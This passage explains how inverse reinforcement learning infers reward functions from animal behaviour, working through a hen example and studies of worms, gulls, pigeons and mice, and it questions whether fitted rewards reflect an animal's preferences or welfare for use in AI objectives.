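# Inferring animals' reward functions from their behaviour, and whether AI objectives could use them

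## What does it mean to infer an animal's reward function from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from a record of an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the aim is to find one under which the behaviour would make sense. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and algorithms followed two years later. Engineers have applied them mostly to people, such as drivers and helicopter pilots. A smaller group of neuroscientists and ethologists has tried them on animals, which cannot describe their goals, so their movements are much of the available evidence.

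Inverse reinforcement learning is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Ideas about animal learning helped inspire ordinary reinforcement learning, and researchers now also use it to explain how animals learn. Niv (2009) describes how computational accounts of conditioning draw on reinforcement learning, with a single number, the reinforcement signal, directing what the animal learns.

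### One hen and two floors

Suppose a hen can move freely between a cage with a wire floor and a patch of ground covered in litter, a loose material such as wood shavings that she can scratch and bathe in. Once a minute, an observer records where she is and what she does next.

The hen's *state* is the floor she is standing on, either wire or litter. Her *actions* are to stay or to cross. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given her current state and action. We assume that crossing always succeeds, although in a crowded pen another bird might block the gap. Her *policy* is the probability that she takes each action in each state. One complete policy is to cross 80% of the time when on wire and stay 95% of the time when on litter.

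The hen's reward function might be 1 for each minute on litter and 0 for each minute on wire. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At 0.9, a minute on litter counts 1 now, 0.9 if it is a minute away and 0.81 if it is two minutes away. The *value function* gives the total discounted reward she can expect from a given state onwards. If she is on litter and stays there, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If she is on wire and crosses at once, she gets 0 now and the 10 a minute later, which is worth 9. If she waits a minute before crossing, she gets 8.1. So a hen with this reward function does best to cross immediately and stay on the litter.

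In general form, the value of a state under the best policy is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, and p(s′ | s, a) the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Mathematicians call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process, because the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on how the hen got there. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found it to be by far the most popular model of the observed agent.

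That calculation went from reward to behaviour, which is the forward problem. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the hen's movements and the layout of the pen, but not the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a map from a reward function to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that map. In Arora and Doshi's formal definition, the researcher has the decision process without its reward, along with recorded sequences of states and actions, and looks for the reward function that best explains those sequences. In practice this often means solving the forward problem many times. The researcher proposes a reward function, computes how a hen with that reward would behave, compares the result with the real hen's behaviour, adjusts the reward function and tries again.

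### What a hen at 80% reveals

Real hens do not cross every time. If the model hen always took the best option, a single trip to the wire would refute every reward function that favours litter. Many IRL methods deal with this through *softmax choice*, the assumption that better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value:

P(a | s) = exp(c · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c · Q(s, a′))

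Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and the sum runs over all available actions. The scale factor c is the *choice consistency*. When c is close to zero, the hen picks at random, and when it is very large, she almost always takes the better option. Rawat and Rust (2026) write the same formula with the inverse of c in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in economics.

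Take the simplest case. An experimenter lets the hen choose between litter and wire, and returns her to the start after each trial, so that nothing later depends on the choice and Q is just the reward. She picks litter in 80% of trials. Dividing one softmax probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 = c × (reward of litter − reward of wire)

Suppose the log-odds of a hen choosing litter equal the difference in reward between her two options multiplied by c, a measure of how consistently she chooses the better one. If she picks litter 80% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39, and we can infer only that product from her choices. The rewards differ by 1.39 if c is 1, by about 0.28 if c is 5, and by 2.77 if c is 0.5. A hen who cares a great deal about litter but chooses erratically can therefore produce the same 80% as one who barely minds but chooses very steadily.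 Another hen who picks litter 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, but she may want litter more or may only be more consistent.

The hen's choices also leave the zero point undetermined. Adding 100 to both rewards, or subtracting 100, doesn't change the difference between them. The 1.39 is therefore equally consistent with a hen who is content on wire and happier on litter and with a hen who is miserable on both but slightly less so on litter. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how well the hen's life is going.

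Rawat and Rust point out that researchers interpret the randomness in the other 20% of her choices in different ways. Economists usually assume that the chooser always takes her best option, but that the observer sees only some of her reasons. For example, the hen may go to the wire on some mornings because she is thirsty and the drinker hangs over it. One early Bayesian version of IRL instead treats such choices as failures to pick the best option. Both interpretations use the same softmax form, but on the economists' interpretation, her trips to the wire express what she wanted just as much as her trips to the litter do.

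Once the hen is back in the pen and her choices have consequences, the log-odds measure a difference in Q, which includes future rewards. From the wire, crossing was worth 9 and waiting a minute 8.1, a difference of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same rewards would give a difference of only 0.5. To match an observed 80%, choice consistency would have to be 1.54 in the first case and 2.77 in the second, assuming that the hen expects to choose well afterwards. Researchers often fix the discount factor in advance. Zheng (2023), in the master's thesis *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to estimate it from behaviour instead, with animals as the application. Both approaches require assumptions. An AIhub introduction to the subject makes the general point that nobody can infer a reward function from a policy without assuming something about how rewards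 produce policies.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons to recover reward functions. The scientific reason was that reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how humans and animals learn, and such a model needs a reward function. Teaching slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. The practical reason was that a designer who wants a machine to behave well in some domain may find it easier to collect demonstrations than to write down what counts as doing well.

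The practical use is more developed than the scientific one. Arora and Doshi describe how engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust report that Google's researchers fitted a route preference function to 110 million Google Maps trips and obtained recommendations that improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. The abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents the scientific use as finding the reward function that a natural system is optimising, which assumes that the system is optimising one. For a hen, this is a hypothesis. A fitted reward function does not by itself confirm it, because the fitting procedure returns its best candidate whether or not the hen optimises anything.

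A designer could also skip the reward and copy the behaviour directly. Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, treats the record as a list of situations and responses and trains a program to reproduce the responses. It doesn't assume that the demonstrator was pursuing anything. If a hen on wire crossed 80% of the time, the program trained on her record would do the same, only because the hen did.

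A copied policy can fail when the surroundings change. Suppose the farmer puts four more sections of wire floor between the cage and the litter, so that the hen needs five steps instead of one. The copied policy has no entries for the new sections, but the reward function can still be used. If the new wire earns the same 0 as the old, setting out is worth 10 multiplied by 0.9 five times, or about 5.9, while staying on the wire forever is worth 0, so the model predicts that she will make the walk. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general argument that even a slight change in how the environment responds can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies and needs extending only to new states. The extension is still a guess, because the hen may not find a long stretch of wire as tolerable, minute for minute, as a short one.

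Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 demonstration by Fu and colleagues, who used a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a version trained by imitation failed completely. A version given a reward function that Fu and colleagues had inferred in a form meant to be portable developed a new crawling gait. But the proof behind the method requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that reward depends only on the state. A hen's pen probably violates both conditions, since other birds get in the way and the effort of walking may itself reduce her reward. More generally, several reward functions can fit her behaviour in the old pen equally well but predict different behaviour in the new one. The McGill slides list the portability of rewards as a "presupposition", which seems accurate.

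Economists rely on the same presupposition when they predict the effects of an untried policy. In Rawat and Rust's example, Denmark had long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate had varied little, so there was little evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, computed how the same people would behave under other taxes, and concluded that a different mix of taxes would leave most Danes better off. That conclusion goes beyond prediction because it treats preferences recovered from behaviour as a measure of how well people fare. Anyone who wants to use a hen's inferred reward on her behalf makes the same assumption about her.

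### Four things called "reward"

The step looks easy partly because of the word "reward". It sounds like something pleasant or beneficial, and people who study behaviour use it for at least four things.

In IRL, reward is a number fitted as part of a model, such as the difference behind the 1.39. Researchers include it because it helps predict choices, and they can rescale it freely as long as they adjust the choice consistency to match.

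In a laboratory, "reward" usually means the food or water that an experimenter hands out. Many learning experiments use this directly as the reward in the model, with each drop of juice entered as a 1. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes this kind of model fitting (a bandit is a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs) as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), since both infer a decision process from behaviour. But IRL can also be used when the experimenter gives no reward. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) raised nematode worms at 20 °C with plenty of food, then put them on a plate with a temperature gradient and no food. The worms gathered around the temperature at which they had been fed. The researchers recovered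 a reward function from the worms' tracks and took it to represent chiefly the worms' "preference", an interpretation that Neuroscience News repeated in its headline, *What Do Animals Want?*

For many neuroscientists, reward means a signal in the brain, typically one involving dopamine. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this signal with rewards inferred from behaviour, using recordings of mice exploring an arena where nobody gave them anything. Models that fitted one fixed reward to each situation correlated moderately with the recorded dopamine levels. Models that fitted a distribution of rewards did better, and did best when the distribution could be skewed. This is evidence that a fitted reward can track something inside the animal, but the result does not rest entirely on behaviour, because the choice of a skewed distribution came from earlier findings about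 dopamine. It is also unclear whether dopamine is the reward itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite work in which dopamine activity reflects the prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. This error can be small even when the reward is large, if the animal expected a large reward.

The fitted reward is also distinct from the animal's welfare, or how well her life goes for her. If the litter were damp and full of parasites, the hen might go on choosing it 80% of the time while her health declined, and the fitted difference would still be 1.39 divided by c. No experimenter gave her anything for crossing, nobody measured her dopamine, and the calculation did not include whether crossing did her any good. Calling the fitted number a "reward" does not show that it tracks her welfare. Her choices may well be evidence about her welfare, but it takes a further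 argument to show that they are.

People can often avoid this problem by saying what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* objects that IRL makes a person communicate by acting, when asking for coffee at eight every morning would be far easier than making it several days running. A hen cannot tell us what she wants, which is a reason to take her behaviour seriously but also to worry about misreading it, since she cannot correct the result. The use that some writers on AI ethics have in mind also differs from the helicopter's. They want an AI system that pursues its own tasks while giving the hen's interests some weight, not one that acts like a hen. Could the number fitted to her behaviour stand in for her preferences in that system's objective? If so, would the system be serving the hen, or only a summary of what she did with the floors somebody gave her?

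## How is a single, fixed reward recovered from an animal's movements?

The early animal studies made the simplest assumption, that an animal has one reward function throughout a recording. Three of them, all from 2018, covered worms on an agar plate, seabirds on foraging trips and pigeons in a flock. They had small datasets and used assumptions that later researchers have dropped, including the fixed reward, but they still show most clearly what goes into a fitted reward.

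Yamaguchi and colleagues' worm study has the most explicitly described procedure. It has five phases: recording the animal, choosing the states, modelling how the animal would move without control, turning the recordings into a time series of states, and estimating the reward.

### Five phases with a worm

For each assay, the researchers put 80 to 150 nematodes in the middle of an agar plate 14 cm long and filmed them for 60 minutes. The worms rarely touched at that density, so the researchers treated each one as if it were alone. They used three temperature gradients along the plate: 14–20 °C, 17–23 °C and 20–26 °C. They had raised the worms at 20 °C and expected them to move up the first gradient, stay near the middle of the second and move down the third.

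Next, the researchers defined a worm's state as the temperature, T, and the rate at which it was changing for the worm, dT. A state might be "18 °C and getting warmer". They didn't use position on the plate because a worm cannot tell where on the plate it is. They included dT because earlier experiments had shown that a type of temperature-sensing neuron, called AFD, encodes it.

The third phase models how a worm would move if it weren't steering. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that a crawling worm tends to keep crawling the same way. A worm that is warming slowly will be slightly warmer a moment later and still warming at about the same rate, with some random variation in both the temperature and the rate. They modelled this variation as a bell curve, though they note that the mathematics did not require it.

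Tracking software then supplied each worm's path, which the researchers converted into a sequence of temperatures and rates of change. That left the estimation, which rests on one formula:

π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) × exp(v(s′))

Here P(s′ | s) is the chance that an unsteered worm in state s would next be in state s′, v(s′) is the value of that next state, and π(s′ | s) is the chance that the real worm goes there. Suppose an unsteered worm is equally likely to be warmer or cooler next, and the warmer state has a value 1 higher. The exponential of 1 is about 2.72, so the real worm's odds of warming are 2.72 to 1, and it warms about 73% of the time.

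In this model, the value of a state is its expected future reward minus the total penalty for steering. The penalty at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Raising the probability of an option from 50% to 73% incurs a penalty of about 0.11. The formula has no separate parameter for choice consistency because the model fixes the scale by setting one unit of reward equal to one unit of penalty, which is an assumption.

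The formula also saves a great deal of computing. Instead of testing one candidate reward after another, Yamaguchi and colleagues could look directly for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, and then read off the reward from

r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

where the sum runs over all possible next states.

The researchers divided the possible combinations of T and dT into a grid and estimated a separate value for each cell. Worms rarely passed through some cells, so the estimates for those cells might depend on a few chance movements. The researchers therefore added a penalty for large differences between the values of neighbouring cells, reasoning that animals act alike in similar states. To check that the penalty helped, they simulated worms with a value function they had made up and tried to recover it. The penalty cut the error on held-out data by 88.1%.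 For the real worms, they chose the strength of the penalty by fitting to eight-ninths of the data and predicting the rest. However, if worms had a sharp aversion that began at a particular temperature, this method would blur it.

### Fed worms, starved worms and missing neurons

For worms raised with food, the fitted value peaked at a steady temperature of 20 °C. The worms favoured states in which they were warming when below 20 °C and cooling when above it, a pattern Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. They also tended to stay at their current temperature, even away from 20 °C. This isothermal migration matches an old observation that nematodes crawl along lines of constant temperature.

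Observation alone shows that fed worms gather near 20 °C, but IRL added an account of how they get there. When the researchers refitted the model with temperature alone as the state, it predicted the worms' next movements significantly worse than the model that also included the rate of temperature change (p = 0.0002). So the worms seem to respond to the rate of change as well as to the gap between the current temperature and the familiar one. An earlier model had assumed cruder control, in which the worm switches abruptly between two responses.

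The fitted function passed two other checks. Simulated worms that followed it from 15, 20 or 25 °C mostly ended up around 20 °C. When the researchers scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times while keeping their general rhythm, neither migration pattern came close to its original strength (p < 0.001 for each).

They then repeated the experiment with worms raised at 20 °C without food. These worms avoided the temperature that the fed worms sought. The fitted value was lower at 20 °C than at nearby temperatures, and the directed pattern disappeared, which suggests that the starved worms were escaping based on temperature alone. They still followed paths of constant temperature.

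This reversal matters for anyone who wants to interpret a fitted reward as a preference. The plate was the same for both groups and had no food on it. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that directed migration comes from a learned association between a temperature and food, while isothermal migration may be innate. If so, the reward is high at 20 °C because fed worms have learned to associate that temperature with food, and a keeper who provided only the temperature would not be giving them the food it signals.

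Because the researchers had fed or starved the worms themselves, they could separate the two groups and fit one fixed reward function to each. The fed worms presumably grew hungrier during their hour on a plate without food, but a fixed function cannot represent that change. Later methods let the reward change during a recording.

Some of the best evidence that the fitted functions reflect something inside the worm comes from worms with missing neurons. Yamaguchi and colleagues bred strains in each of which one type of neuron died. Worms without AWC or ASI neurons behaved normally and yielded functions similar to those of normal worms. Worms without AFD neurons moved toward the cold. Their fitted value rose steadily as temperature fell and no longer depended on the temperature's rate of change, as one would expect if AFD supplies that information. This confirmation is only partly independent,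 because knowledge about AFD was the reason for including rate of change in the model. But the fitting procedure did not force the AFD strain to lose that dependence while the other two kept it.

Worms alternate long, fairly straight runs with sudden sharp turns, and the runs supplied far more data points. The fitted function captured the gentle steering during the runs but had no detectable relationship to the rate of sharp turns. The method could miss rare behaviour in other animals too. A hen might flee a rival twice a day and spend hours pecking at litter, and a fit that weights every moment equally would mostly describe the pecking.

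Yamaguchi and colleagues write that they identified which states are "pleasant and unpleasant" for the worm. The tracks show only which states the worms steer towards and away from. This behaviour doesn't establish whether a worm has preferences that matter morally.

### Scoring whole routes

The bird studies use a different technique, maximum-entropy IRL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers. The technique starts from *features*, measurable properties of a state that might matter to whoever is travelling. For taxi drivers, these included road type, speed and left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, and the task is to find the weights.

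A gull might have three routes home of equal length. One crosses three squares of sea, another crosses two and the last crosses one, and the rest of each route is over town. Over many trips, she crosses an average of 2.4 squares of sea. The method requires the model gull to match that average, but many different mixes of routes would do so. She might take the three-square route 70% of the time and the one-square route 30%, never using the middle one. Or she might take the three-square route 40% of the time and the two-square route 60%.

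Ziebart and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is as noncommittal as possible while still matching the averages. It has a simple form:

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f lists the route's feature totals, θ the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward get equal probability, and a route with more reward becomes exponentially more likely.

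The program starts with a weight of zero on sea, so the model gull takes each of the three routes a third of the time and averages 2.0 squares of sea. The real gull averages 2.4, so the program raises the weight a little, recalculates the model's average and repeats until the two averages agree. This happens at a weight of about 0.64, with the model gull taking the three routes on 55%, 29% and 15% of trips. A real landscape has far too many routes to list, so the program works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each step, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each place.

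Maximum entropy differs from the softmax choice applied to the hen, who compared the actions open to her at each moment. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that assigns probabilities one step at a time, using the best value of each action, splits them evenly at the first junction. The separate route then gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third.

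They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features. Given only the start and destination of a new trip, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement was modest, and most of the predictive success came from knowing the destination. They also acknowledge that recovering the driver's exact weights is an ill-posed problem, since many sets of weights would make the same driving optimal.

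The formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Where outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This is reasonable for a taxi but may not be for an animal, since a gull in a crosswind may plan her whole route around the randomness.

### Filling the gaps in a seabird's track

GPS records from seabirds often have missing stretches, and Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate where the birds probably went. The same group had already applied IRL to seabirds in 2017, more to predict tracks than to explain them, although Yamaguchi and colleagues thought their own later study was the first to use IRL to identify a freely behaving animal's strategy.

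Ogawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories*, describe Hirakawa and colleagues' 2018 method and compare it with their own. The map is a grid, and the bird can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Ordinary IRL on such a grid tends to produce direct routes, but a real seabird may wander. Hirakawa and colleagues therefore defined the state as a position plus a time step. The model bird must arrive at a set time, so it can take a detour on the way.

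With 43 tracks for training and 10 for testing, this method had an average error of 5.33, against 12.20 for drawing a straight line across the gap. The error measures how far the points on each track lie from the nearest point on the other, and Ogawa and colleagues do not state its unit. The version without time had an error of 5.80, and Ogawa and colleagues' own variants reached about 5.1 to 5.2 when they picked moves at random according to the fitted probabilities. With ten test tracks and a standard deviation of around 3 for each method, these differences are too small to rank the IRL versions with any confidence. The difference in speed was much larger. One update of the weights took over six hours with the time-based method and about 11 seconds with the faster one.

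Low error in this task is weak evidence about preferences, because the model is given both ends of the gap and several quite different reward set-ups fill it about equally well. Ogawa and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier versions handled distance. A diagonal step covers more ground than a step north or west, but those versions did not account for this in the reward, so the model favoured diagonals. They corrected it by dividing the reward by the length of the step. Without the correction, the model would have wrongly suggested that seabirds prefer to fly north-west.

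The features cause even more trouble. For *Trajectories Prediction of the Black-Tailed Gull Using the Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Takemura, Suzuki and colleagues fitted GPS loggers to gulls that breed on Kabushima Island, next to a city in northern Japan. The gulls eat anchovies at sea, insects in rice paddies and waste from fish markets. The researchers used a government map that classifies each 100-metre square as one of 12 types, such as rice field, building or sea. They made four feature maps for each type. One marked the squares of that type, and the other three recorded how close each square was to the nearest one, on different distance scales. The fit assigned a weight to each of the resulting 48 features.

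The gulls favoured "sea" and "other land". The model could only infer preferences among categories that a land-use agency had drawn up for other purposes, and "other land" includes ports, artificial land and athletic stadiums. A gull looking for fish scraps at a port and one crossing a running track would therefore raise the same weight. Takemura and colleagues call this their biggest problem, because no finer map existed. They also worry that long flights over the sea dominated the fit and left too little information about choices over land.

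### A pigeon among pigeons

A bird in a flock responds mostly to other birds, so a map of the ground is of little use. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*, Pinsler, Maag and colleagues (2018) gave each pigeon its own reward function and defined its features relative to the pigeon's companions. They used existing GPS recordings of homing pigeons, taken every 0.2 seconds. Their main tests used a homing flight by nine birds, with 150 time steps (30 seconds) for training and the next 150 for testing.

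They gave the model six kinds of feature. Three came from the standard theory of flocking, in which each bird stays close to others, avoids crowding them, and heads the same way. One penalised strong acceleration. The last two penalised flying at the back and on the right of the flock, because an earlier analysis of the same pigeons had found that leaders tend to fly in front and to the left.

Pinsler and colleagues modelled one bird, pigeon A, using four selections of these features and compared her simulated path with the real one. The richest selection, which included every other bird as well as the flock's average position, had an error of 0.14 on the training stretch and 0.29 on the test stretch. A selection built around the back and right features did a little better on the test stretch, with an error of 0.27. The simplest selection used only the flock's average position and had an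 error of 0.39 on both stretches. The simulated pigeon flew with the flock in all four cases.

In that last result, a reward based on the flock's average position was enough to produce flocking, but the authors think it unlikely that a real pigeon keeps track of that average. A reward can therefore reproduce the birds' behaviour well without showing what they care about, or even whether they use the feature it is based on.

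Pinsler and colleagues also tried to infer a leadership hierarchy from the weights, counting pigeon A as pigeon B's follower if A's reward depended unusually strongly on B. Some feature sets gave circular hierarchies. The back and right features gave more plausible ones, but the researchers had chosen those features based on a finding about where leaders fly, so some agreement with that finding was to be expected. No hierarchy held up consistently across flights. However, a reward function learned on a homing flight still produced sensible movement when they transferred it to a free flight around the birds' home. This gives some support to the claim that rewards are portable, within one flock and between two kinds of flight.

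*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) reports that guppies valued moving together more than heading for shelter. The method had first been tested on simulated animals, where it recovered the true costs. *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons using inverse optimal control* (2026) treats following a leader as tracking a path, and its intended use is in drone swarms. For a drone designer, it hardly matters whether the pigeons really have the fitted reward, as long as the drones stay together.

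### What the researcher has already decided

Before fitting starts, the researcher has decided what the modelled animal can perceive and what it could care about. Fitting can reject a feature by giving it a weight near zero, but it cannot add one that the researcher left out. For example, researchers cannot detect a preference for warming with a worm model that omits dT, and no weight in the gull model could single out fish markets.

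The assumed dynamics matter just as much, and they are easier to overlook. Pinsler and colleagues let a pigeon accelerate in any direction and left wings and wind out of the equations. In the worm model, the fitted value is what remains after subtracting the movement expected from an unsteered worm. For the worm that moves somewhere warmer 73% of the time, the difference in value between warmer and cooler is 1 if an unsteered worm would do so half the time, about 0.6 if it would do so 60% of the time, and 0 if it would do so 73% of the time, though the recorded movements are the same in each case. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted the amount of random variation to the data, but they assumed that an unsteered worm basically carries on as before.

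Leaving out discounting is also a modelling choice. The worm and pigeon models count later rewards at full weight, which means a discount factor of 1. Using a factor of 0.9 per step in the worm equations would not change the predicted movements, but it would add to each state's inferred reward one-ninth of that state's value in the undiscounted fit. A factor of 0.5 would add all of that value. The temperatures that the worms already favoured would gain the most, and the inferred reward of 20 °C for a fed worm would be considerably higher than in the published fit.

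## What if the animal's goals change from one moment to the next?

Suppose the hen picks litter in 80% of trials when she isn't thirsty, but wire in 80% when she is, because the drinker hangs over the wire. If she is thirsty in half the trials, she picks each floor 50% of the time overall. The log-odds are then zero, so a fixed reward function fitted to all the trials gives both floors the same reward, even though she preferred one floor in each state. The rewards always differed by 1.39 divided by the choice consistency, in favour of litter when she wasn't thirsty and wire when she was.

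Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem in worms by feeding one group, starving another and fitting each separately. That doesn't work for an animal that gets thirsty, drinks and wanders off within a few minutes. Since 2022, several teams studying animals have built methods that let the reward function change during a recording and estimate when it changed. Most have tested them on the same mice in the same maze, so we can check whether the methods infer the same goals.

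### Twenty mice in the dark

The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021). The labyrinth is a set of corridors that keep forking. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) counts 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 locations in all. The home cage connects to the central junction, and a mouse can reach any dead end from that junction in six moves. At a junction, the mouse can go left, go right, turn back or stay.

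Two groups of ten mice moved freely through the labyrinth for seven hours. The researchers had kept the first group short of water, and they put a water port at one of the dead ends. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The second group was not short of water and had no port. Mice in both groups still made over a hundred trips each.

### Goals that fade in and out

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, replaced the fixed reward with a changing mixture of *goal maps*. A goal map gives every location a reward, just as an ordinary reward function does. The mouse's reward for location s at time t is

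r(s, t) = Σ α(k, t) × u(k, s)

where u(k, s) is the reward of location s on map k, α(k, t) is the weight of that map at time t, and the sum runs over the maps. Suppose one map gives 1 at the water port and 0 elsewhere, and another gives 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. With weights of 3 and 1, the mouse is drawn mainly to the water. If the weights later become 1 and 3, it is drawn mainly home. The weights also take over the job of choice consistency, because larger weights make the mouse's choices less random.

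The program has to find both the maps and the weights. It starts with random values, improves the maps while holding the weights fixed, then the weights while holding the maps fixed, and repeats. If the weights could take any value at any moment, the model could fit almost any behaviour, so Ashwood and colleagues assume the weights drift in small random steps. They reason that thirst, hunger and fatigue change slowly compared with individual decisions.

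The program estimates one sequence of weights for all the trips it analyses, so those trips need to resemble each other. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, 200 by the water-restricted mice and 207 by the others, with one data point per second. They fitted the model to 80% of these trips and tested it on the rest. The usual score in such tests is the *held-out log-likelihood*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the animals' actual moves in data not used for fitting. A higher score is better.

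For the water-restricted mice, the score levelled off at two maps, one peaking at the water port and the other at home. The weight on water started high and fell while the weight on home rose, and home became the more rewarding location after about six seconds. For the other mice, two maps did best. One was again a home map. Ashwood and colleagues call the other an "explore" map, because it gave rewards at many locations, with a very high one close to home and a very low one at home itself. In both groups, the model with changing rewards predicted the held-out moves far better than two fixed-reward methods, although Ashwood and colleagues had also used the held-out trips to choose that model's settings.

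Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling weight on water to satiation and fatigue, but the weights may reflect the stage of the trip more than the condition of the mouse. Six seconds is too short for a mouse to get very tired. At one location per second, it is about how long a mouse needs to get from the central junction to the port, which then gives no more water for 90 seconds.

### Goals that switch

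A mouse might instead have one goal at a time and switch abruptly between goals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models a mouse as having several complete reward functions, called intentions. Exactly one intention is active at each step, and the probability of the next one depends only on the current one. The observer sees the moves but not the intentions.

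To infer both, they used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden states and refitting the model. In the hen example, suppose the program currently assumes that she picks wire 80% of the time when thirsty and litter 80% of the time otherwise, and that her internal state stays the same from one trial to the next 90% of the time. She was certainly thirsty on the previous trial, and now she picks litter. Either she is still thirsty and made an unusual choice (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or her thirst has passed and she made a typical one (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The chance that she is still thirsty is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. If she picks litter again on the next trial, the chance that she is thirsty drops to 32%.

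In practice, the program also uses what she does afterwards. After estimating these probabilities for every step, it refits each reward function, giving the most weight to the steps at which that intention was probably active. It then re-estimates the probabilities and repeats the process. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so researchers usually run it from several random starting points.

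Zhu and colleagues did the refitting with inverse Q-learning, which relies on the same link between log-odds and Q values as the hen example. The program counts how often the mouse took each action at each location, takes logarithms, and subtracts the part of Q that comes from future rewards. This leaves linear equations for the immediate rewards, which the program can solve directly.

Zhu and colleagues analysed the same 200 and 207 trips. They chose two intentions for each group using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises models with more parameters. For the water-restricted mice, they labelled the intention that led straight to the water port "thirsty" and the one that led back to the entrance "tired". They found that these mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the other way round. They labelled the other group's intentions "exploring" and "tired".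 Their method predicted held-out moves better than Ashwood and colleagues' method in both groups, and they concluded that an animal's goals probably change in steps.

I'm wary of leaning on that comparison for the conclusion about steps, for several reasons.

 

Zhu and colleagues ran their method from ten starting points and kept the run with the best score on the test data, which inflates the score. Their method also gives every action at every location its own reward, whereas Ashwood and colleagues' method gives one reward per location. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues' method predicted better even when both methods had only one intention, so at least part of its advantage doesn't come from modelling goals as changing in steps. Ashwood and colleagues' method also fits one set of smooth weights to 200 trips. If every mouse switched abruptly but at a different moment, the best shared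 weights would still change gradually.

Two of the researchers behind the smooth model later favoured switching too. *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint by Jha, Geadah and Pillow, reports that the earlier model's weights had switched abruptly even though that model assumed smooth change. Their new method, discrete dynamical IRL, also uses expectation-maximisation and one reward map per internal state. It adds a preference for staying in the same state and another for giving neighbouring locations similar rewards.

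Jha and colleagues' main advance was to fit each of the ten water-restricted mice separately. They dropped the first 20 minutes, when the mice were still learning the maze, and kept an average of 15,000 one-second steps per mouse. Predictions typically stopped improving at about three internal states. Every mouse had a water-seeking state, which it was in about 30–40% of the time. The other two states covered different kinds of exploration. Five mice used all three states about equally, while the other five mostly used two. In one mouse, the water-seeking state had a 93% chance of continuing each second, which implies an average stretch of about 14 seconds. Jha and colleagues did not compare their method's predictions with those of any other method.

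### Goals that depend on the past

In both switching models, the chance of a switch depends only on the current internal state, not on where the mouse is, and a location's reward doesn't depend on where the mouse has just been. But a mouse that has just arrived at the water port is in a very different situation from one that has just drunk there.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, relaxed both assumptions in a model called SWIRL. The chance of switching goals depends on the mouse's location, and the reward depends on its current and previous locations. This also let them use longer recordings of the water-restricted mice, split into 238 stretches of 500 steps each, compared with about 20 steps per trip in the earlier work.

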